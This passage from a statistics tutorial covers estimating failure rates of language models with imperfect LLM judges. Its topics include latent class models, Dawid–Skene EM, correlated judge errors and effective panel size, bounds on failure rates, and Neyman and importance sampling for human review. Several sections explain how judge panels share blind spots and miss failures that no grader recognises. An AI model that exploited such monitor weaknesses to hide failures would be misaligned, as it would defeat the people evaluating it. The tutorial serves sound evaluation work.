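*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* makes the opposite recommendation because it considers a different change, in which the grader's error rates depend on which model wrote the outputs. Rogan–Gladen then fails if the calibration set comes from another model. If specificity in the running example were 97% on the new outputs but the team still used 98%, the corrected rate would be 1.2%. PPI++ did much better in the paper's tests, but it had labels from each model being measured. With such labels, Rogan–Gladen was also much less biased, though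 its intervals were still far wider than those of PPI++.

The two recommendations are compatible. A team that can label a random sample of the outputs it is measuring should use PPI++, or calibrated scores if the judge provides them. A team that has to use a calibration set with a different share of failures should use Rogan–Gladen, but it needs good evidence that the judge's error rates are the same on the outputs being measured.

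### The methods compared

The label counts below are those needed for a standard error of 0.05 percentage points in the running example. They assume random labelling and, except in the last row, unlimited graded outputs. A team would expect only four failures in 4,000 labels, so these large-sample figures are better for comparing methods than for planning a study.

| Method | Main assumption | Human labels needed | When failures are rare |
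|---|---|---:|---|
| Human count | Labelled outputs are a random sample of those being measured | 4,000 | Unbiased, but the sample may contain no failures |
| Rogan–Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets | 100,000 | Uncertainty about specificity dominates, and estimates are often negative |
| PPI | Random labelled sample | 79,000 | False alarms add noise, and estimates can be negative |
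| PPI++ | Random labelled sample | 3,800 | λ shrinks towards zero, so it is little better than a human count |
| Calibrated scores | Random labelled sample, and a score that rises with the chance of failure | 3,100 with the invented judge | Useful if the highest scores are mostly failures |
| Constrained maximum likelihood | Random labelled sample, and ranges that contain the true error rates | 200 if the error rates are known exactly and the grader has labelled 100,000 outputs | A small mistake in the false-alarm rate can bias the result badly |

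## Estimating grader accuracy without reference labels

Reference labels are slow and expensive to produce. The main way to do without them is to use latent class models, which treat each output's true label (failure or non-failure) as unobserved and estimate the graders' error rates from how often the graders agree. Much of the theory comes from medicine, where a definitive test can be too expensive or risky to give to everyone. The standard version assumes that graders make mistakes independently, but language models often don't.

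### What agreement reveals

Suppose three graders label the same outputs. Conditional independence means that, among outputs with the same true label, one grader's mistakes don't help predict another's. The probability that all three flag an output is then:

θ × Se₁ × Se₂ × Se₃ + (1 − θ) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × (1 − Sp₃)

If a grader passes the output instead, its Se becomes 1 − Se in the first product and its 1 − Sp becomes Sp in the second. Let xᵣ be 1 if grader r flags the output and 0 if it passes it. The general formula for one output's verdicts is:

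θ × ∏ Seᵣ^xᵣ (1 − Seᵣ)^(1 − xᵣ) + (1 − θ) × ∏ (1 − Spᵣ)^xᵣ Spᵣ^(1 − xᵣ)

Each product runs over the graders. The likelihood is the product of this expression over all the outputs, and the analyst looks for the failure rate and error rates that maximize it.

Agreement is informative because, under conditional independence, only the true label can make two graders flag the same outputs more often than chance. The excess has a simple form:

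P(both flag) − p₁ × p₂ = θ(1 − θ) × J₁ × J₂

A grader with a J of 0 agrees with the others no more than by chance. With three graders, comparing the three pairs shows which grader is weakest.

### Expectation-maximisation on a small table

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate observers' error rates by alternating between guessing the true labels and updating the rates. In one of their examples, five anaesthetists rated patients' fitness for surgery.

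A smaller data set comes from *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988). Three radiologists each read the chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lung lining. Here, thickening corresponds to a failure. The last column gives the result of the first expectation step, explained below.

| Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 | Men | Probability of thickening |
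|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Flag | Flag | Flag | 34 | 99.97% |
| Flag | Flag | Pass | 12 | 90.3% |
| Flag | Pass | Flag | 19 | 97.9% |
| Pass | Flag | Flag | 11 | 90.2% |
| Flag | Pass | Pass | 23 | 10.5% |
| Pass | Flag | Pass | 59 | 2.2% |
| Pass | Pass | Flag | 21 | 10.4% |
| Pass | Pass | Pass | 1,513 | 0.03% |

**Starting values.** The majority vote supplies a first guess at the true labels. 76 men, or 4.5%, were flagged by at least two readers. Reader 1 flagged 65 of those 76 and 23 of the other 1,616, which gives a starting sensitivity of 85.5% and a starting specificity of 98.6%. The same calculation gives starting values for the other two readers.

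**Expectation.** Bayes' rule turns these values into a probability for each pattern of verdicts. For a man whom only reader 1 flagged:

- with thickening: 0.0449 × 0.855 × 0.250 × 0.158 = 0.00152
- without thickening: 0.9551 × 0.0142 × 0.9635 × 0.9870 = 0.0129

The probability of thickening is 0.00152 / (0.00152 + 0.0129), or about 10.5%.

**Maximisation.** The analyst now recounts the cases, using each man's probability as a fraction of a case. The 23 men whom only reader 1 flagged count as 2.4 cases. The whole table contains 79.7 cases, of which reader 1 flagged 65.8, so the estimate of that reader's sensitivity falls to 82.6%.

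The new values go back into the expectation step, and the cycle repeats until the numbers stop changing.

| | Majority vote | After one cycle | Final estimate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Share of men with thickening | 4.5% | 4.7% | 5.4% |
| Sensitivity, reader 1 | 85.5% | 82.6% | 76.5% |
| Sensitivity, reader 2 | 75.0% | 70.3% | 64.4% |
| Sensitivity, reader 3 | 84.2% | 81.2% | 74.9% |

Scoring the readers against the majority vote overstates their accuracy because each reader's own vote helps decide the majority. The final sensitivities are also imprecise, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points, because the table contains only about 92 estimated cases.

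The method can work well when the graders are people working separately. EACL's *Aggregating MA* (2021), a set of conference slides, reports that the method recovered the correct label for 743 items (about 93%) in a language task, three percentage points better than a majority vote.

### Counting equations and unknowns

The data must contain at least as many independent counts as there are unknowns. With R graders, the unknowns are R sensitivities, R specificities and the failure rate, which makes 2R + 1. The graders' verdicts can form 2ᴿ patterns, but the pattern counts must sum to the number of outputs graded, so only 2ᴿ − 1 of them are independent.

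| Graders | Unknowns | Independent counts |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |
| 5 | 11 | 31 |

Three graders are therefore the minimum for one population. They give seven equations for seven unknowns, so the solution usually reproduces the table exactly, and a good fit is not evidence that the errors are independent. Walter and Irwig point out that their X-ray results are also consistent with readers 1 and 3 sharing errors. A fourth grader leaves six spare equations, which can be used to test the fit.

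Two graders are enough to estimate accuracy without reference labels if both label two populations with different failure rates. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, assumed that each test has the same error rates in both populations. This leaves six unknowns (two sensitivities, two specificities and two failure rates), and each population provides three independent counts, which give six equations in total.

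Their example compared two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, in a school district and a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the school district group and 71.7% of the sanatorium group were infected, and that the sensitivity was 96.6% for the Mantoux and 96.9% for the Tine. The sanatorium study had also given both tests to 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by bacterial culture. In those patients the sensitivities were 97.0% and 96.7%, both within half a percentage point of the estimates.

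For a language model, the two populations might be replies to ordinary requests and replies to jailbreaks. Their failure rates must differ, because otherwise the second population gives the same equations as the first. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, warn that the method can also perform very poorly when the rates are similar.

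The assumption of equal error rates is harder to meet. Replies to jailbreaks may contain more borderline cases than plain refusals do, and a grader could easily make more mistakes on them. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) likewise says that a judge's error rates can depend on the records it reads, so an analyst cannot generally apply error rates measured on one agent to another. Splitting a single test set at random would keep the error rates equal, but it would also make the failure rates equal.

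### The mirror-image solution

Even with enough equations, every latent class model has a second solution that fits just as well. In the X-ray data, the second solution implies that 94.6% of the men have thickening and that reader 1 has a sensitivity of 1.1% and a specificity of 23.5%. The two classes have swapped names, which statisticians call label switching. In general, the swap replaces θ with 1 − θ, Se with 1 − Sp, and Sp with 1 − Se.

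The swap also changes the sign of J, so the usual remedy is to assume that J is positive, meaning that the grader is more likely to flag a failure than a non-failure. Hui and Walter needed this assumption for only one of their two tests. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which fits Dawid and Skene's model to the verdicts of model judges, picks the solution that agrees better with the majority vote. This fails if most judges are worse than chance.

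Some judges are worse than chance. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open-weight models judge answers to reasoning questions under three prompts and on two sets of items, giving 42 combinations. J was zero or negative in seven of these, all with the harder items and a prompt without the reference answer. Without labels, the estimate for a worse-than-chance judge is the reverse of the truth.

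A positive J is enough to rank models by their flagged rates if the judge gives pass-or-fail verdicts and has the same error rates for every model. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, prove that this does not hold for scores with three or more levels, where two sets of judge error rates can fit the same scores but imply opposite rankings. They suggest trying a range of assumptions about the judge's accuracy to see whether the ranking changes. In their tests, rankings were stable on some benchmarks but not on Omni-MATH, a set of difficult maths problems.

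### Failures that no grader recognises

Shared mistakes can bias a latent class model's accuracy estimates without leaving any trace in the data. Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 outputs are failures. Thirty of these are of a kind that all three graders miss. Each grader independently catches 95% of the other 70, and none raises a false alarm.

| Graders that flag the output | Expected number of outputs |
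|---:|---:|
| 3 | 60.0 |
| 2 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 930.0 |

We would expect exactly these counts if the evaluated model had 70 failures and each grader caught 95% of them. The latent class model therefore estimates a failure rate of 7% and a sensitivity of 95%, but the true failure rate is 10% and each grader catches 66.5% of the 100 failures.

Adding more graders with the same blind spot would not help. Even ten of them would pass the 30 hidden failures, and the latent class model would fit the spare equations perfectly. In effect, the model counts an output as a failure only if the graders can recognise it as one.

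Shared false alarms push the estimate the other way, and they matter more when failures are rare. Suppose three graders with the running example's error rates judge 100,000 outputs, of which 100 are failures and another 100 are acceptable but look so dangerous that all three graders flag them. These false alarms are only 0.1% of the acceptable outputs, yet the latent class model would estimate a failure rate of 0.2%, twice the true rate, and a sensitivity of about 95% instead of 90%.

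The same thing happens with real medical data. Lewis and Torgerson describe a comparison of three imperfect tests with a definitive one on 666 observations. The latent class model estimated the disease rate at 42% when it was 54%, and overestimated the tests' accuracy.

### How many independent judges a panel contains

The usual measure of shared errors is the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as the panel. Give each of k judges a 1 for a wrong verdict and a 0 for a correct one. If every judge's errors have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the panel's average is:

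[k × σ² + k(k − 1) × ρ × σ²] / k² = σ² × [1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k

The average of n independent judges has a variance of σ² / n. Setting the two equal gives the effective panel size:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

As k grows, n approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.4, no number of judges is worth more than 2.5 independent ones.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families as judges on 1,000 sentence pairs. Each judge decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label for each pair was the majority answer from 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges.

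All nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, barely more than the best single judge's 71.8%. In a simulation where each judge kept its own error rates but erred independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time.

Ambiguous questions may explain some of these errors, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. It was equivalent to 1.99 on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

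Choosing judges from different companies helps less than one might expect. Kohli's three most correlated pairs all crossed company lines, and the most correlated was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, built a panel of ten judges by giving five open-weight models two styles of prompt each. The panel was equivalent to 3.51 independent judges on RewardBench and 2.89 on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons. On RewardBench, judges with different prompt styles shared errors as much as judges with the same style, and judges from different families shared slightly more than those from the same family. On another dataset, judges from the same family shared more errors than those from different families, but the panel was still equivalent to only 3.36 independent judges.

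More capable judges were more accurate but even less independent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of a RewardBench sample, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three had an effective size of 1.41 independent judges. Adding five weaker open-weight judges to a panel of six leading models raised its effective size from 1.88 to 3.83. But the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading judges on their own. Effective size measures how much the votes overlap, so a panel with a larger effective size can still be wrong more often if its judges are less accurate.

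Counting every vote as separate evidence also makes confidence intervals too narrow. Hossain and colleagues compared a significance test that counted votes this way with one that treated each item as a single observation. In up to 28% of their comparisons, only the first test found a significant difference.

A team without reference labels cannot use the effective size to detect shared errors, because calculating ρ requires knowing which verdicts were wrong. In the example with 30 hidden failures, the true correlation between the graders' errors is about 0.90, so the three graders are equivalent to 1.07 independent graders. If the team took the latent class model's labels as the truth, it would count those 30 shared errors as correct verdicts and find almost no correlation.

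### Repeated verdicts from one judge

Some teams ask one judge the same question several times instead of using several judges. If the verdicts on an output were independent given its true label, the number of flags would follow a binomial distribution, with one flag probability for failures and another for non-failures. Three verdicts per output would then be enough to estimate the judge's error rates.

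Zhang and Martinez tested this assumption on 52,500 verdicts, ten for each item under each of the 42 combinations. On the easier items, ten verdicts carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, because a judge that is wrong about an item tends to be wrong every time. Under the binomial model, this consistency looks like accuracy, so the model underestimated the judges' total error rate (missed failures plus false alarms) in all 42 combinations. None of its 95% intervals for the share of wrong answers that a judge accepted contained the true value.

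Their alternative, a beta-binomial model, gives every output its own probability of a flag. These probabilities vary around an average of Se for failures and 1 − Sp for non-failures, and one extra parameter, ρ, controls how much they vary:

- flags for a failure: beta-binomial with parameters Se × s and (1 − Se) × s
- flags for a non-failure: beta-binomial with parameters (1 − Sp) × s and Sp × s
- s = (1 − ρ) / ρ

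When ρ is close to 1, most outputs get either ten flags or none. Estimating ρ raises the minimum number of verdicts per output to five, because four can leave two different solutions.

On the easier items, the new 95% intervals contained the true share of accepted wrong answers about 90% of the time, but they averaged 53 percentage points wide, compared with 4 for the binomial model. In simulations with a total error rate of 25 points and ten verdicts per output, the beta-binomial estimate was 2 points too low at a correlation of 0.5, 10 points too low at 0.75, and 19 points too low at 0.9. In the real data, correlations on the easier items ranged from 0.50 to 0.93.

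The beta-binomial model also relies on the assumed shape of the distribution to distinguish acceptable outputs from failures that the judge consistently misses. If the judge passes both ten times out of ten, its verdicts on them are identical.

### Modelling the correlation between graders

With several graders, the analyst can add a term for each pair that tends to make the same mistakes. For two graders and a true failure:

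P(both flag) = Se₁ × Se₂ + covariance

Four graders form six pairs, and each pair can have one covariance for failures and another for non-failures, which adds 12 unknowns when there are only six spare equations. The analyst must assume that some covariances are zero, fix some of the error rates, or use a Bayesian model with prior information about these unknowns.

The choice can roughly halve the estimate. Lewis and Torgerson work through an example with 200 subjects and three tests, which were positive 44% of the time on average. The estimated disease rate was 36.2% with a covariance between the second and third tests, but 18.3% with all three tests independent. They recommend comparing how well different versions of the model fit, but a wrong version can fit perfectly, as the hidden failures in the earlier example show.

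Other models specify where the dependence between graders comes from. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) gives each item its own difficulty, so graders can share errors on hard items and still be independent at a given level of difficulty. Difficulty probably explains only part of the dependence between model judges. In Kohli's study, differences in difficulty, measured by human disagreement, explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

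*AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) lists two recent methods built for model judges. CARE separates the ratings into a few shared influences and a remainder, while the other method uses Ising models, borrowed from physics, to let judges' verdicts depend on each other. Such methods need a way to tell which shared influence is the true label and which is a common bias. Ahn's own method instead addresses the number of items needed, and it needs far fewer than Dawid and Skene's model. On a five-point scale, it has five unknowns per judge rather than 20 because it uses the order of the scores. For pass-or-fail verdicts, however, both models have two unknowns per judge. Ahn's method also still assumes that judges err independently once the output's quality is fixed.

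More sophisticated ways of combining votes did little to improve the accuracy of Kohli's panel. Dawid and Skene's method was right on 70.7% of the sentence pairs, slightly fewer than the majority vote. On another language task, it was right 89.5% of the time, compared with 88.7% for the majority vote and 91.2% for the best single judge.

### Anchoring with a few reference labels

Some reference labels settle which class is which and can expose failures that every grader misses. In the example with 1,000 outputs, a random sample of 100 would contain about ten failures, about three of them hidden. It would have about a 96% chance of containing at least one hidden failure. The labels must come from reviewers who can recognise these failures, and the sample must include outputs that every grader passed.

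Zhang and Martinez measured how much labels help by fitting their model to labelled and unlabelled items together. For judges with a J of about 0.16, labelling 5% of the items (five to seven items) cut the average error in the estimated share of correct answers from 28.6 percentage points to 3.0. For judges with a J of 0.62 or more, the estimate was already within 2.5 points and labels changed it little.

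The improvement for weak judges is partly an artefact of how Zhang and Martinez chose the labelled items. They kept the share of correct answers among those items close to the true share, which a real team wouldn't know. A random sample of six items has a standard error of nearly 20 points by itself. They acknowledge that their design overstates the benefit, especially for the smallest samples.

Labels also let analysts use judges that are worse than chance. Li (2026) points out in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* that a judge right 30% of the time on a yes-or-no question is as useful as one right 70% of the time, once the analyst knows to reverse its verdicts. On four benchmarks, keeping all the judges and calibrating them gave better probabilities for individual items than keeping only the five most accurate. However, Li used half of each benchmark for calibration, which is far more than a few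 labels.

If a team has a random labelled sample and only wants the failure rate, PPI++ is still the safer choice. Zhang and Martinez acknowledge that such methods rely on fewer assumptions than their own. A latent class model is more useful for estimating the probability that each output is a failure.

### Reporting a range

A team that cannot justify any assumption about shared errors can still report the range of failure rates that fit its data, an approach called partial identification. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that this range runs from 0% to 100% without further restrictions. The range is this wide because the graders might produce the same patterns of flags for failures as for non-failures, and then their verdicts would contain no information about the failure rate. Assuming that failures get at least as many flags as non-failures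 doesn't narrow the range, because the two could still get equally many.

Lower limits on the grader's accuracy do narrow it. If sensitivity is at least a and specificity is at least b, then:

(p + b − 1) / b ≤ θ ≤ p / a

The upper limit holds because the flagged outputs include at least a fraction *a* of the failures. The lower limit subtracts the largest possible number of false alarms. Negative lower limits become 0%, and upper limits above 100% become 100%.

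In the example with hidden failures, at least one grader flags 7% of the outputs. Suppose reference labels show that the three graders together catch at least 60% of failures and pass at least 99% of acceptable outputs. The failure rate must then lie between 6.1% and 11.7%, which includes the true rate of 10%. If the team used the latent class model's figure of 95% as the minimum sensitivity instead of 60%, the upper end would be 7.4% and the range would exclude the true rate.

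For the running example, lower limits of 90% on sensitivity and 98% on specificity give a failure rate between 0.09% and 2.3%. The upper end is high because specificity could be anywhere from 98% to 100%, and at 100% every flag would be a real failure. Narrowing the range requires an upper limit on specificity too.

Keeping each grader's verdicts separate, instead of only counting votes, can also narrow the range. In a test on toxic comments with three language models, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer roughly halved its width by using limits for each model. A team can also use unanimous verdicts to limit the failure rate. In the example with hidden failures, all three graders pass the same 93% of the outputs. If human review shows that at least 95% of these are acceptable, the failure rate is at most 1 − 0.95 × 0.93, or 11.7%, however closely the graders' mistakes are related.

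## Choosing which outputs people review when failures are rare

If people review a random sample from the running example, they spend nearly all their time on acceptable outputs. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a random sample of 1,000 outputs contains one failure on average, and 37% of such samples contain none. The team can use the grader's labels to choose outputs that are more likely to be failures. It can still estimate the failure rate without bias if it knows each output's chance of selection and no output has a chance of zero.

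### Two-phase sampling

In two-phase sampling, the grader labels every output, and people then review a planned sample of flagged and unflagged outputs. Flagged outputs usually have a much higher chance of selection, π. To correct for this, the analyst gives each reviewed output a weight of 1/π, so an output with a 1-in-50 chance stands for 50 outputs. With y equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate is:

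θ = (1/N) × the sum of y/π over the reviewed outputs

Each failure adds 1/π to the sum with probability π, so on average it counts once. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published this estimator in 1952.

*Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) used such a design to check software that redacts names, race and similar details from documents. A language model assessed 4,879 documents. The researchers then gave each of the 2,081 short ones a 3.84% chance of human review and each of the 2,798 long ones a 0.715% chance, so each short document reviewed represented about 26 short documents, and each long one about 140 long documents.

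The analyst can also use the judge's scores in the estimate itself. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) recommends a "doubly robust" estimator, which resembles the earlier method of calibrated scores but weights each reviewed output's prediction error by 1/π, where π is the output's selection probability. Bad predictions make the result less precise but don't bias it in large samples, because the team set the selection probabilities.

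In the running example, suppose people review all 2,088 flagged outputs and 500 of the 97,912 unflagged ones. The flagged outputs contain 90 failures and each has a weight of 1, while each reviewed unflagged output has a weight of 196. The estimated failure rate is 0.09% if the 500 unflagged reviews find no failures and 0.29% if they find one. About 95% of samples this size would contain none of the ten missed failures, so the estimate is usually slightly low and occasionally far too high.

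### How many failures could the grader have missed?

If reviewers find no failures in 500 unflagged outputs, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate among all unflagged outputs is about 3/500, or 0.6%. That allows for about 590 missed failures. Adding the 90 known failures gives an upper limit of about 0.68% on the overall failure rate, nearly seven times the true rate.

To put an upper limit of 100 on the number of missed failures, reviewers would need to read about 2,900 unflagged outputs and find no failures, which would take 46 hours at 57 seconds each. A sample that size has a 26% chance of including at least one of the ten missed failures. Finding one would raise the upper limit to about 160.

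Reviewing every flagged output is a poor way to get a low upper limit on the overall failure rate. A random sample of the same total size, 2,588 outputs, would contain two or three failures on average, giving an upper limit of 0.24% or 0.30%. The two-phase design finds far more failures, but it uses four-fifths of its reviews on 2% of the outputs.

### Neyman allocation

The statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out in 1934 how to divide a fixed number of reviews between groups, or strata, to minimise the variance of the estimate. Let Wₕ be the share of all outputs in stratum h, Sₕ the standard deviation of the labels in it, and nₕ the number of reviews there. If each sample is a small part of its stratum, the variance of the estimated failure rate is:

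the sum of Wₕ² × Sₕ² / nₕ over the strata

One more review in stratum h lowers this by about Wₕ² × Sₕ² / nₕ². If the reduction were larger in one stratum than in another, moving a review there would improve the estimate. At the best allocation the reductions are all equal, so:

nₕ is proportional to Wₕ × Sₕ

For yes-or-no labels with failure rate q, the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)). The running example has two strata:

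| | Share of outputs | Failure rate | Standard deviation | Share × standard deviation | Share of reviews |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 2.1% | 4.3% | 0.203 | 0.0042 | 30% |
| Unflagged | 97.9% | 0.01% | 0.010 | 0.0099 | 70% |

Each flagged output is 20 times as likely to be reviewed as an unflagged one, but there are 47 times as many unflagged outputs, so most reviews go to unflagged outputs. Reaching a standard error of 0.05 percentage points takes about 800 reviews this way, compared with 4,000 if outputs are chosen at random. If the team instead divided its reviews in proportion to the size of each stratum, it would need about 3,800, the same as PPI++ with random labelling.

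The gain from unequal sampling depends on how much the strata differ. In Kim's examples, it reduced the number of human reviews by at most 12.9%. Those calculations assume that human ratings vary equally in both strata, but in the running example the variance is about 400 times as high among flagged outputs as among the rest.

If some outputs take longer to review, the quota also depends on the time per review, cₕ, and becomes proportional to Wₕ × Sₕ / √cₕ (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026, *TS-Neyman*). If flagged outputs took four times as long to read as unflagged ones, their share of the reviews would fall from 30% to 18%.

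The fivefold saving applies to the standard error but not to the upper limit on the failure rate. Of the 800 reviews, about 560 would be of unflagged outputs, and 94% of such samples would contain no failures, in which case the upper limit would exceed 0.6%. A random sample of 800 would have an upper limit of 0.37% if it contained no failures and 0.59% if it contained one. A team that must show that failures are rare still needs to review many unflagged outputs.

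Splitting the outputs into narrower score bands reduces the standard error further. The next table shows 1,000 reviews divided among the score bands of the invented judge from the earlier threshold table.

| Judge's score | Outputs | Failures | Reviews | Weight of each review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 or more | 160 | 60 | 82 | 2 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 420 | 20 | 95 | 4 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 1,508 | 10 | 130 | 12 |
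| 0.3 to 0.5 | 5,001 | 6 | 184 | 27 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 12,990 | 3 | 209 | 62 |
| Below 0.1 | 79,921 | 1 | 300 | 266 |

This design reaches a standard error of 0.05 points with about 355 reviews. However, a single failure from the lowest band would count as 266 failures, more than the true total.

### When the guessed standard deviations are wrong

The table uses the true number of failures in each band, which a real team has to guess. Moderate errors in the guess add little reviewing. If the team in the running example underestimated the failure rate among unflagged outputs by a factor of ten, it would need 31% more reviews to reach the same standard error. Guessing high is safer, because overestimating the rate by the same factor would also require 31% more reviews but would put more reviews into the unflagged outputs, which tightens the upper limit.

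A guess of zero is much worse, because people would then review only flagged outputs. Verification bias would keep the estimate at 0.09% no matter how many they reviewed.

A small pilot can easily give an estimated standard deviation of zero, because about 99% of pilots with 100 unflagged outputs would contain no failures. *When and How to Pilot* (2026) proves that in two-group experiments with yes-or-no outcomes, a pilot of any finite size can show no variation in exactly one group. *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (2022) splits the main sample evenly when this happens.

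Morikawa and colleagues simulated five strata with error rates from 2% to 35% and compared each method's average squared error with that of the ideal Neyman allocation, using between 100 and 2,000 labels. Setting quotas from a small pilot gave an error 4 to 38 times as large as the ideal. Updating the estimates after every label and always sampling where the next label seemed most useful gave an error 5 to 79 times as large. With equal quotas, the error was only 1.4 to 1.5 times as large. Their own method, which draws a plausible standard deviation for each stratum at random before choosing where to sample next, stayed within about 15% of the ideal. They advise setting a minimum quota for every stratum.

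Basing quotas on the judge's confidence can also increase error. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this on 19 question-answering systems, each with 1,000 answers that people had checked against the cited evidence. They divided each system's answers into ten bins by automatic score and used 250 labels per system. Compared with quotas proportional to bin size, quotas based on the scores lowered the average squared error for 13 systems and raised it for six. The changes ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase.

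For the system with the largest increase, the top bin's scores were close to 1, which implied that almost all of its answers were fine. The bin's quota fell from 25 labels to five, but people judged only 77% of its answers to be supported by the evidence. For the system with the largest reduction, the human labels within each of the five lowest bins really were all the same, so moving labels elsewhere did no harm.

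When failures are rare, it is better to start by oversampling flagged outputs and setting a large minimum for unflagged ones than to use the proportional quotas within score bins that Liu and colleagues recommend. Proportional quotas are a sensible start when failures are common, but they save only about 4% of the reviews in the running example.

Learning the quotas from a pilot can also make confidence intervals too narrow. In the same study, blending pilot-based quotas with score-based ones gave lower error than score-based quotas alone for 17 of the 19 systems. But when the pilot labels were pooled with the later ones, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time, because the usual formula does not account for the pilot results' influence on which labels people collected next.

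### Active testing and importance sampling

A team can give each output its own chance of selection instead of setting quotas for a few groups. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) describes the item-by-item version of Neyman allocation, in which that chance is proportional to the square root of the output's expected contribution to the variance. Active testing applies this kind of selection to model evaluation, using a model's predictions to choose the test items that seem most informative. Importance sampling is the general technique of sampling more often where failures seem likely and using weights to correct for the uneven sampling.

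Inverse-probability weights keep the estimate unbiased even if the predictions are wrong, as long as every output has some chance of selection. But a failure in an output that looked safe can have a very large weight. Suppose one of the running example's missed failures had a 1-in-10,000 chance of review. If the sample included it, it would count as 10,000 failures and add ten percentage points to the estimated rate. Nearly all other samples would miss it and give a slightly low estimate.

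Pinterest uses importance sampling to estimate the share of views that go to content violating its policies (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). An item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and with a risk score from a separate model. A small constant added to the score keeps every item's chance above zero. Language models label most of the sample, and people check a random part of it. In three policy areas, using the risk score multiplied the share of violations in the sample by 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4.

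Relying too heavily on the risk score is counterproductive. Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violations, with 10,000 labels. They raised the score to different powers, where 0 ignores it and higher powers favour risky items more. They then calculated the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. It falls when a few items have most of the total weight.

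| Power of the risk score | Width of the confidence interval | Effective sample size |
|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | 46% narrower than at power 0 | not given |
| 2 | about 15% narrower than at power 1 | 800 |
| 4 | 2.9 times as wide as at power 1 | about 100 |

When an unusual rise triggers an alert, Pinterest reruns the labelling and has experts check the violations that contribute most to the estimate. The experts can remove a heavily weighted false positive, but only the wider human checks can find a violation that the labeller missed.

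Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that weighting questions individually did no better than uniform sampling on four benchmarks with known answers. They used a smaller model to predict which questions would be hard for the model under test. When the smaller model was confident on a question that the model under test might get wrong, that question had a low chance of selection and a large weight. These mismatches were common enough to cancel the benefit of targeting hard questions.

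Their solution was to group the questions. The smaller model answers each question ten times, and questions whose answers always agree go into one stratum. The others go into four strata according to how much the answers vary. If p is the average share of the ten answers that match the most common one, each stratum's quota is proportional to:

number of questions × (√(p(1 − p)) + 0.75)

The square root is never more than 0.5, so before rounding no question is more than 1.67 times as likely to be selected as another. This limits the reduction in labels but also prevents extreme weights. For the same average squared error, the method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than uniform sampling (22.9% fewer on average). On difficult science questions, for example, 22 labels gave the same error as 30 uniformly sampled ones when GPT-5.4 Nano predicted how difficult the questions were for GPT-5.4.

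In a separate comparison, the method's squared error was 83.7% of uniform sampling's. Using the true standard deviations would have lowered that only to 82.8%. But Liu and colleagues tested only questions with answers that software can check. Safety failures that occur once in 1,000 free-text replies would be harder, because the method would save much work only if the sampling rates differed greatly between strata.

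### ALE: making rare failures common enough to count

Choosing outputs carefully for review doesn't help if the model hasn't produced any failures. If a model fails once in 100,000 replies to a prompt, estimating its failure rate by counting takes hundreds of thousands of replies. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, October 2026) describes a way to avoid generating that many replies. It requires access to the model's token probabilities before and after a fine-tune (additional training) that made the failure rarer.

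**Amplify.** At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or part of one. ALE reverses the fine-tune's effect on these probabilities and then pushes further in that direction:

log p(α) = log p(base) + α × [log p(base) − log p(fine-tuned)] + a constant

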